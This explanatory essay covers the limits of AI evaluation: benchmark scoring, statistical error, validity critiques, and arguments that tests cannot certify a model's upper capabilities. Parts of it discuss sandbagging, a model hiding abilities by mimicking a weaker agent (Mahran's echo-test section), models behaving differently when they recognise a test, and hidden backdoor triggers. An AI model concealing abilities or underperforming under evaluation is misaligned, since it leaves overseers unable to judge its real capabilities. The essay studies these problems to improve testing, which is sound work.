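# Can AI Models Be Evaluated? The Limits of Testing and the Case for Imperfect but Useful Tests

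## What an AI evaluation is and what its score is asked to show

An AI evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some resemble school exams, while in others a model spends hours repairing software or is observed doing real work. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and governments treat those scores as evidence of what the model can do.

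*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces AI evaluation to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. It set researchers concrete problems, gave them public data to work with, and scored their systems on data the systems had not seen. Those scores measured progress on a specific problem. People now also use scores to judge whether a model reasons like a scientist, is too weak to help a hacker, or will do useful work in an office. Some researchers argue that no set of tests can certify what a model can or cannot do. Others object that scores do not measure the abilities they are supposed to measure, and others argue that flawed tests still tell us enough to be worth running. To judge between these views, it helps to know how a score is produced.

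### From one question to a published score

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions come from a larger set, GPQA, on which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

One of its chemistry questions and the answer key together make up a task. Software called the harness adds instructions to the question before sending it to the model. The harness also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and in more elaborate tests it supplies tools, memory and retries. The model then writes some reasoning and an answer. It may pick B on one run and C on another, so careful evaluators ask the same question several times. A grader, here a short program that looks for a letter in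 the reply, compares each answer with the key and records a one if they match or a zero if they don't. The published score is the average of those ones and zeros.

Each of these steps requires a choice. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond. The programs word the instructions differently, vary in whether they put a general message before the question, and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but 198 questions are too few to show whether that spread is more than chance.

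The harness matters far more once a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix 500 real bugs in public software projects. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. A score on such a test therefore measures the model and the harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definitions.

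How evaluators connect to a model can also change its score. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut replies short or returned errors, and that one lost the setting for how long the model should reason. The developer Minimax reported that its own model's score on a simulated customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to it.

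Grading rules can produce misleading scores. Random guessing scores about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI measured one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, at 15% over 16 runs. The model had not written its answers in the required format, and the grader gave such answers no credit. Anthropic also describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 was graded as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

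An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task three times in four. If the rule requires at least one success in three attempts (pass@3), its expected score is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If the rule requires success in all three (pass^3), its expected score is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, while pass^3 is better for an airline because each customer gets only one conversation.

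For the leading models it checked, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the GPQA scores that developers reported and its own. But there are exceptions, and outsiders often cannot explain them. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, the developer reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to test settings but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. The remedy is mostly better record-keeping. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends that testers record the model version, host, prompts, reasoning effort and scoring rules, and keep full logs.

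Evaluators ran into many of these problems years ago. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), changed accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a popular test covering 57 subjects. Epoch AI has since found that the prompt usually has little effect on reasoning models in simple question tests. Another example from the 2023 paper remains more relevant. Some of Anthropic's models scored zero on a test of social bias, meaning no bias, but when a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions, it turned out that they were not.

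### How much of a score is luck

Even with every setting fixed, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar ones, and asks how far the observed average is likely to lie from the average over the whole pool. Where every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of that gap, is

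√(p(1 − p)/n)

with p the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For a model that gets 80% on 200 questions, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, about 5.5 points either way, so from 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the pool's true average. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

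If two models are tested separately on 200 questions each and both score around 80%, their scores must differ by nearly 8 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the same level. Giving both models the same questions reduces the necessary gap, because the same questions tend to be hard for both, and much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the necessary gap falls to about 5.5 points under Miller's formula for paired comparison. Leaderboards often rank models on smaller differences. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, points out that two runs of a single model sometimes differ by more than the published scores of two rivals.

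The simple formula also assumes that the questions are independent of one another, and many are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping with real models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeating each question reduces only the noise that comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking everything twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40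 to 60% too small.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 5.5 points above concern the wider population. For the fixed 200 questions, the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers, so the interval is narrower. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. That population is itself an assumption, because experts write test questions rather than drawing them at random from a pool. The calculation also can't establish whether the questions were the right ones to ask.

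### Capability and performance

A model's performance is what it did on a test, while its capability is what it would reliably succeed at if someone properly set it to the task. Burden (2024) illustrates the difference with mazes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A list of mazes solved and failed is performance, while the largest size of maze that a system can reliably solve is a capability, which evaluators must infer from varied results. A single failure is weak evidence about capability. A model can miss an item because of a random slip, an ambiguous question or a grader that misread the answer (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

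If a model solves nearly every 10-by-10 maze it gets, and the mazes are new to it, the result establishes a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. An upper bound would be a claim that it cannot solve anything larger than, say, 20 by 20. Repeated failures on bigger mazes are evidence for such a limit but don't prove it, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or a longer time limit. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and an upper bound is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

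A score can misrepresent the capability it stands for in several ways. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that ImageNet, for years the leading test of image recognition, allowed five guesses per picture, so a system could get full marks for labelling a photograph of a dog "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. A support chatbot may do well on tidy, complete questions but poorly with customers who write in fragments and change their minds halfway through.

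Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data, as if a student had seen the exam beforehand. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that began in July 2026, guards against this by testing models on hidden data. A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once used to test new methods, the best systems now score about 99.87%.

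### Four claims that people draw from a score

When someone reports that a model got 80% on a science benchmark, readers may take away any of four claims, roughly in rising order of strength:

1. The model scored 80% on these items, under these conditions.
2. The model has the ability that the benchmark is named after.
3. The model lacks some further ability, because it failed the harder items.
4. The model will perform this way in use.

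Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with extra assumptions, and that stronger conclusions need more of them. The first claim needs little beyond honest records. Even extending it to similar questions requires that the test data had no influence on the model, that the items are a fair sample, and that there are enough of them. Researchers seldom dispute any of this in principle, but they disagree about the other three claims.

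For the second claim, the items must also represent the ability, and results must carry over to other tests of it. Salaudeen and colleagues applied these requirements to GPQA and judged that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences. Showing competence across specialised sciences in general would require more fields and open-ended questions. They found the claim of general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported and suggested checking it against real graduate exams and reasoning tasks outside science. Comparisons between models can still hold when absolute scores change on a new test. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures, models did 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same.

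The third claim infers a limit from a failure, which requires more evidence than the failure itself, as a case from sociology illustrates. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for job loss in the family. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that before concluding such outcomes are unpredictable, one would have to show that the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough, and the survey included the relevant facts. Anyone who says that a language model cannot do something must similarly show that the prompts, tools and time limits were adequate.

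The fourth claim also depends on the setting, meaning who will use the model, what mix of tasks they will bring, and what happens when it makes an error. A decision to deploy the model depends on all of this and on how much harm each kind of error would do.

### Why different users need different tests

The claim an evaluation score needs to support depends on who is using it. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations used to develop a model, choose between models, decide on deployment and conduct research, and notes that these purposes often have conflicting design priorities.

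Developers want quick tests that report errors in detail, and may be happy with a test that is useless to everyone else. Anthropic advises teams to keep a set of tasks that their agent passes nearly 100% of the time, because a drop in the score then shows that a change has broken something. The same set is no use to a buyer comparing two products. Buyers are interested in the fourth claim, and especially in particular kinds of error. A firm that screens job applicants may care most about never missing a strong candidate, or about never passing a weak one, and average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. Researchers mostly want to support the second claim, and will accept a test with no practical use if it isolates an ability well.

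Governments often use evaluations to judge whether a model is dangerous, and the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark results to help classify models by risk. For this purpose, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests looking at worst cases instead of averages. If a model succeeds at 2% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer hoping to measure small improvements would learn almost nothing from the score and would look for easier tasks. A regulator would want to know which tasks the model completed, and whether it failed the rest because it could not do them or because nobody had set it up properly for them.

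## The case that no set of tests can certify a model

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a regulator can never conclude from current tests alone that a model is too weak to help a hacker, even if it failed nearly every task in a hacking test. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

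On this view, tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but never upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have seen its best performance. Applying a lower bound to other settings requires further assumptions. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set, and the model may do much better at them than its score suggests.

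### What a conclusion of safety rests on

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually argue that a model is safe to release. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to do them. The developer holds the model back if it succeeds and treats it as safe if it fails. Treating it as safe depends on several assumptions. How easy some of them are to defend depends on whether the risk is misuse, in which a person does harm with the model's help, or autonomy risk, in which the model itself acts on aims that its developers did not intend.

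Evaluators need a complete threat model, one that covers every serious route to harm. For misuse, they need to find every route that attackers would find. They can probably manage this against amateurs, but have much less reason for confidence against a government with a large budget and classified expertise. For autonomy, they would also have to anticipate routes that no human has noticed. A language model trained partly on genetic data, for example, might recognise biological threats that biologists have missed.

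A proxy task is adequate only if any model that fails it is also unable to do the harmful task. If the proxy for breaking into a company's network is writing a program that exploits a known flaw, a model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify a proxy for misuse risks if they understood the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify one for autonomy risks, because a model may reach the same end by means that don't require the tested skill.

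Evaluators must also put enough effort into elicitation. In one case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of memory flaws to 71% after researchers changed the software around it. To assess misuse, evaluators need only get more out of the model than attackers would. Developers can give them an advantage by letting them use a version without safety training, or by training the model further on dangerous tasks, while allowing the public only monitored access. That advantage disappears if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. To assess autonomy, evaluators can't use human attackers as a benchmark, so they would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. This is difficult because the model might pick up a missing skill from material it encounters during a task, or might deliberately underperform,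 which researchers call sandbagging.

The remaining assumptions concern the next model. Developers want a warning before they build something dangerous, because someone could steal a model, or it could escape control, before its release. They test for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear first, as basic programming presumably comes before writing well-hidden malicious code. The warning comes early enough only if the harmful capability really requires the precursor and the gap between them is longer than the interval between tests. There is no gap if a single improvement in training produces both skills at once. Evaluators would also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including data, algorithms and computing power, and use that information to forecast capabilities accurately. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible if developers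 report honestly, but they don't think anyone can currently justify relying on the precursors, the gap or the forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart still want evaluators to run the tests. They propose that developers publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and that regulators stop development if a test reveals danger or the defence falls short. Regulators would find it hard to judge whether a defence falls short, because each assumption can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Barnett and Thiergart ask for "very high probability" in high-risk cases but give no method for estimating it.

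### From a few cases to a large family

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) state the question mathematically in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A claim such as "this model can add" covers a family of tasks, in this case every pair of numbers someone might ask the model to add. They define a capability as a summary of the model's results over the whole family, such as its average error or the number of cases it gets wrong. An evaluator must estimate this summary using only the graded answers to a limited number of questions, and may choose each question based on the earlier answers. To count as certification, the estimate must fall within a stated margin of the true value, with a stated probability, for every model in some broad class.

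For averages over questions from one known source, certification is possible by the same reasoning as Miller's error bars, however the model works inside. The job gets harder when a model has to serve many different sources of questions, which Wu and colleagues call environments. If m environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to sample every one of them, and the number of questions grows in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the margin of error. If the environments overlap, one shared sample can serve them all, and it is enough to ask a number of questions on the order of

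(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the allowed probability that the estimates fall outside the margin. V, the χ²-radius, measures how far the best shared sample is from the environment that fits it worst.

If 1,000 companies each draw their questions from their own half of a common bank, an evaluator can sample the whole bank and then, for each company, count the questions in its half double and ignore the rest. V is then at most 1. At 95% confidence, going from 10 companies to 1,000 less than doubles the number of questions in the formula. If the companies had nothing in common, the same increase would multiply the number by 100.

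The results are much worse for rule-like abilities, where the claim is that a model gets every case right, or all but a few. Picture a program that adds perfectly except on one hidden block of consecutive inputs. Unless a test question lands in the block, the program's answers are identical to those of a perfect adder, and no analysis of the answers can separate the two. Wu and colleagues prove that, when inputs are n binary digits long, an evaluator with T questions cannot reliably estimate the number of failures to within M if

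T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

Two whole numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million) can form roughly 1.1 trillion addition problems. Even the best-chosen test of one million problems would miss a randomly placed block of 270,000 wrong answers about three times in four. A small program could still contain such a block, because checking whether an input lies between two fixed numbers takes very little code.

Those 270,000 failures amount to about one sum in four million, so a test of a million random sums could certify that the program is almost perfect on average, but not that it never fails. The difference is unimportant for most uses of an adding program, but it becomes serious where a single failure would be a disaster or where an attacker can search for one.

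Extra knowledge about a model can make even rule-like claims easy to certify. Suppose evaluators know that a model computes whether certain digits of a binary number contain an odd number of ones, but don't know which digits. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model with the wrong rule has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to the neural networks behind language models, though they haven't proved it, and they leave open what kinds of structure would permit certification.

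### Why a judge can certify a difference but not a sameness

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) looks at whoever grades the answers. In this theory, an agent's perception sorts all possible inputs into groups. Mahran calls this sorting the agent's partition. The agent cannot tell inputs in the same group apart, so it always gives them the same response. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it draws every distinction the other draws.

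Mahran gives an example in which each worked solution to a problem has either valid or flawed reasoning and ends in a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final digit, so it sees ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution that it can't tell apart. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the judge shows a model a solution and accepts any reply that ends in the same digit.

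Consider three models that take this test:

- The full reader takes in both the reasoning and the digit, but always replies with a valid solution that ends in the right digit.
- The digit reader never looks at the reasoning, and gives the same replies as the full reader.
- The misreader also looks only at the digit, and mistakes every 8 for a 3.

The full reader and the digit reader give the same responses to all 20 solutions, so the judge cannot tell the two readers apart. The misreader gives the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to one ending in 3. The judge can tell those two solutions apart, so it catches the misreader on at least one of them.

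An agent that perceives fine detail can ignore some of it and answer as a coarser agent would. A coarser agent can't imitate a finer one, because it can't tell apart some inputs that the finer one can. So if a model is trying to pass and fails, the judge has found a distinction that the judge draws and the model doesn't. A model that passes draws at least the judge's distinctions but may draw many more, so the judge can never certify that the model perceives only as much as the judge does.

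This is a problem for evaluators looking for concealed abilities. If they treated failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment, they would wrongly flag the misreader, which is weak but not concealing anything, and clear the full reader, which is. Adding a second judge that checks the reasoning raises the standard, so a cooperative model can now prove that it reads the reasoning. But if the full reader keeps giving its old replies, it fails exactly as the digit reader does, and the judges still can't tell concealment from weakness. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

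The theory has limits, most of which Mahran acknowledges. It covers only what a model can tell apart, and telling inputs apart is necessary for ability but far from sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input passes every echo test without understanding anything. The theory also sorts inputs into sharp groups, while real perception is fuzzier. A judge can be sure of finding a weakness only by trying every input. To conceal its abilities perfectly, a model must know how a weaker agent would behave and imitate it without error. Mahran proves that this is possible in principle, but not whether any actual model can do it. Evaluators may also be able to check the model's answers against a source it doesn't control, such as a system log.

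### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Even with a fully cooperative model, a test that finds nothing leaves room for a good deal. Say evaluators run 100 independent trials of a harmful task and the model succeeds in none. If its true success rate per trial is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the 95% upper limit is about 3% per trial. A model with a higher rate than that would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. As a shortcut, statisticians divide 3 by the number of trials, which they call the rule of three.

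If each attack on a model has a 1% chance of success, a test of 100 independent attempts will record no successes 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An attacker who makes 100 attempts on the same model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if attackers can keep trying.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) does similar calculations for eight test suites, including AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a model for harmful output. The table combines Kaur's figures with the 100-trial case.

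| True rate per trial | Chance that 100 trials find nothing | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Trials needed for a 95% chance of finding a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 29,956 |

The largest suite that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, too few for the second row.

These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many variants of a single prompt. If each prompt has 25 variants and the results within each set have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The 100 trials provide about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3% to roughly 10%.

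The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose one test drive in a thousand has snow, the owner drives only in snow, and the car always fails in snow and never elsewhere. There is about a 90% chance that 100 random test drives would include no snow. Srivastava's formula implies that any estimate of the failure rate in use based on 100 such drives would be off by at least 22 percentage points on average, either for this car or for one that handles snow perfectly.

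To see how closely safety tests resemble actual use, Kaur compared the prompts in two test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. But those questions came from ordinary users, and the benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

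### How far the arguments reach

Current tests don't come close to meeting the conditions for certification. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators often see only a model's outputs, and sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. Safeguards on a released model can also hide what it is able to do, and limits on the number of queries can leave evaluators with too few results. Anthropic concedes part of the case in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. It admits that the science of evaluation can't give "dispositive answers" on whether a model has crossed some of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, and it describes the result as a "zone of ambiguity".

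But the impossibility theorems also make assumptions that real tests don't always meet. An evaluator who thinks of snow can drive in it. To rule this out, Srivastava also analyses triggers scattered at random, which no choice of questions makes easier to find, and triggers protected by cryptography, which nobody can construct without a secret key. The hidden block in the addition example is also designed to be out of reach. Someone who planted a backdoor in a model might hide it this well, but the theorems don't establish whether the ordinary mistakes of language models are as hard to find.

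Computer scientists have reached related results using different methods. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. The proof still allows useful procedures for particular cases, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that such limits don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

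None of these arguments weakens a positive result. If a model carries out an attack in a fair test, developers know they need safeguards against at least that attack. Negative results also provide some evidence. Kaur accepts the arithmetic of rare events but disputes that it makes negative results nearly worthless. Suppose a model's rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 harmless outputs, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result barely changes the odds.

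A search that reliably finds dangerous behaviour can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines a team of testers whose method draws harmful output from nine in ten dangerous models and from only one in ten safe ones. A single failed campaign by this team would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. To establish the nine-in-ten figure, the team has to try its method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The figure would also mislead if the model under test recognised the test and held back, so the argument still depends on Mahran's assumption of cooperation.

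Defenders of testing can reply that no engineering test gives certainty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites 1993 work by Littlewood and Strigini on the very large number of trials needed to demonstrate a very small chance of failure. Other fields face the same problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes medical researchers who recommend reporting an upper limit for complications that have not yet occurred, and reliability engineers who reject an estimate of zero for failures they have never seen. Sceptics who demanded certainty would also have to reject most drugs and machines.

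The reply answers a demand for certainty, but Barnett and Thiergart ask for justified assumptions, and other fields have better ones. An engineer who has tested a bridge under one load can use mechanics to predict how it will behave under another. Wu and colleagues find this kind of link between tested and untested cases necessary, and there is no comparable theory for language models. Drug researchers have less theory than bridge engineers, but they can recruit patients who resemble those who will take the drug, and a patient's liver works the same way inside a trial as outside it, whereas a model that recognises a test may well behave differently in it.

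## The case that benchmark scores do not measure ability or usefulness

Most people who use evaluations, such as companies choosing a model or researchers following progress, don't need certainty and would be content with scores that measure roughly the right thing. Some critics think evaluation can provide such scores, but that benchmarks mostly don't, given how people now produce and interpret the results. Measurement scientists, who draw on the methods behind intelligence tests and school exams, object that benchmark designers rarely check what their scores measure. Other researchers would rather give models long, real tasks and study closely what they do.

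In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare benchmarks to the puzzle games on LinkedIn, which tell fast players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The games accurately measure how fast someone solves a puzzle, but nobody has shown that this speed has much to do with being smart.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* to find out how often AI researchers make the same leap. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model then filtered these for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered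 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its designers concluded.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings, and a buyer who has a different one in mind will misread the score. Many of the abilities also combined several skills. A test of "agentic capabilities" may require a model to work out what a user wants and to write its answer in a strict format, and a single score doesn't show which of these the model failed to do.

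The choice of tasks was often just as loose. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. About 12% took all their questions from easily obtained material, and another 27% took some of them from it. Questions chosen for convenience can be subtly misleading. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles harder arithmetic.

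Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84%, readers can't easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to the chance variation that Miller's error bars describe. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

The reviewers found that GSM8K, a popular set of maths problems, is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, although contamination has probably inflated later scores. Its designers wrote the problems from scratch, checked them with human annotators and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. It is harder to justify treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also test reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two.

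The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when a second reviewer assessed 46 of them, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also counts missing evidence rather than wrong scores. A benchmark that doesn't define what it measures and reports no error bars might still rank models correctly, though its users would have little reason to trust it.

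*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) collects criticism of benchmarks from fields including sociology, economics and philosophy. The researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started with well-cited critiques and added work that these cited or that cited them, until they had about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure and the gaming of results.

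One model was very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images that showed a drain, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital would want such a model for untreated patients, who don't have drains. In another case, researchers compared medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted help with, and found no benchmarks for the most urgent requests.

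Eriksson and colleagues looked only for papers that criticise benchmarks, so their collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. In their advice to regulators, they conclude that benchmarks can't be the main evidence that a model is safe, and that a benchmark's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. They want a standard method for judging whether a benchmark is fit for a particular use.

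### Checking a test against other tests

Psychologists have long checked new tests by comparing their results with those of other tests. The results should agree closely with tests of the same trait and less closely with tests of different traits. If a test of shyness ranks people in the same order as a vocabulary test, it is probably measuring vocabulary.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks. They ran 53 models on all of them, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings, and measured how closely the rankings on the rest agreed. Rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as closely as rankings from two reasoning tests.

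For each pair of benchmarks, they also tested whether assuming two separate abilities predicted a model's individual answers better than assuming one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separating reasoning from knowledge improved the predictions by only 0.011. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since the improvement was 0.062 for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

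The form of a test often mattered more than its subject. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When Desai and colleagues separated the tests graded by another AI model from the others, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

BBQ is meant to test social bias, but its scores may also reflect reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of gender bias or because of poor reasoning. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias test for which developers report a new model's score.

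The result on reasoning and knowledge could also arise because stronger models are better at both, much as tall people tend to have both long arms and long legs. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for such a general factor. Their finding means that these benchmarks can't separate the two abilities in the models tested, but better tests might.

### Why a score needs a theory of ability

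Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace many of these problems to a missing step. A benchmark records answers. To get from answers to an ability, an evaluator needs an account of how the ability produces the answers, which Jo and Wilson call a theory of capability. Most evaluators use one without noticing, because averaging the results already assumes something. It assumes that

observed score = true score + error

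where the errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with how able the model is. Psychologists call this classical test theory. Every question counts the same.

Item response theory, which is behind many standardised tests, takes account of how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose one model answers 60% of a set of easy questions (b = 0) and another answers 60% of a set of hard ones (b = 2). Their averages are identical, but the formula gives the first an ability of about 0.4 and the second about 2.4. It also predicts that the second model would get about 92% of the easy questions, and that the first would get only 17% of the hard ones.

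The same set of answers can even produce different estimates of a model's skills, depending on the theory used to interpret them. Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models a range of tasks that included recommending films, judging what caused an event and recognising sarcasm. They then estimated each model's skills in two ways. The first theory assumed that a model needs every skill listed for a question to answer it, and social reasoning was the only listed skill that could account for poor film recommendations. Models that recommended films badly therefore got low marks for social reasoning. The second theory added world knowledge as a skill, so a model might have recommended films badly because it didn't know them, and its better results on sarcasm counted for more. The estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher under the second theory.

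The difference matters to anyone who wants to improve the models. If they lack knowledge, a search tool may be enough, but it won't do much for poor social reasoning. An evaluator can't tell from the answers alone which theory is right, but could find out more by testing the models' knowledge of the films separately. Bean and colleagues recommend this for any test that relies on background knowledge it isn't meant to measure.

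Jo and Wilson add that all these theories come from the study of people, whose mistakes are at least roughly random. A language model's mistakes can depend systematically on how someone words the question. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question, often from the same few authors, so the score mixes the effect of the wording with the model's ability. Asking each question in several ways helps, but nobody knows the full range of wordings real users would choose.

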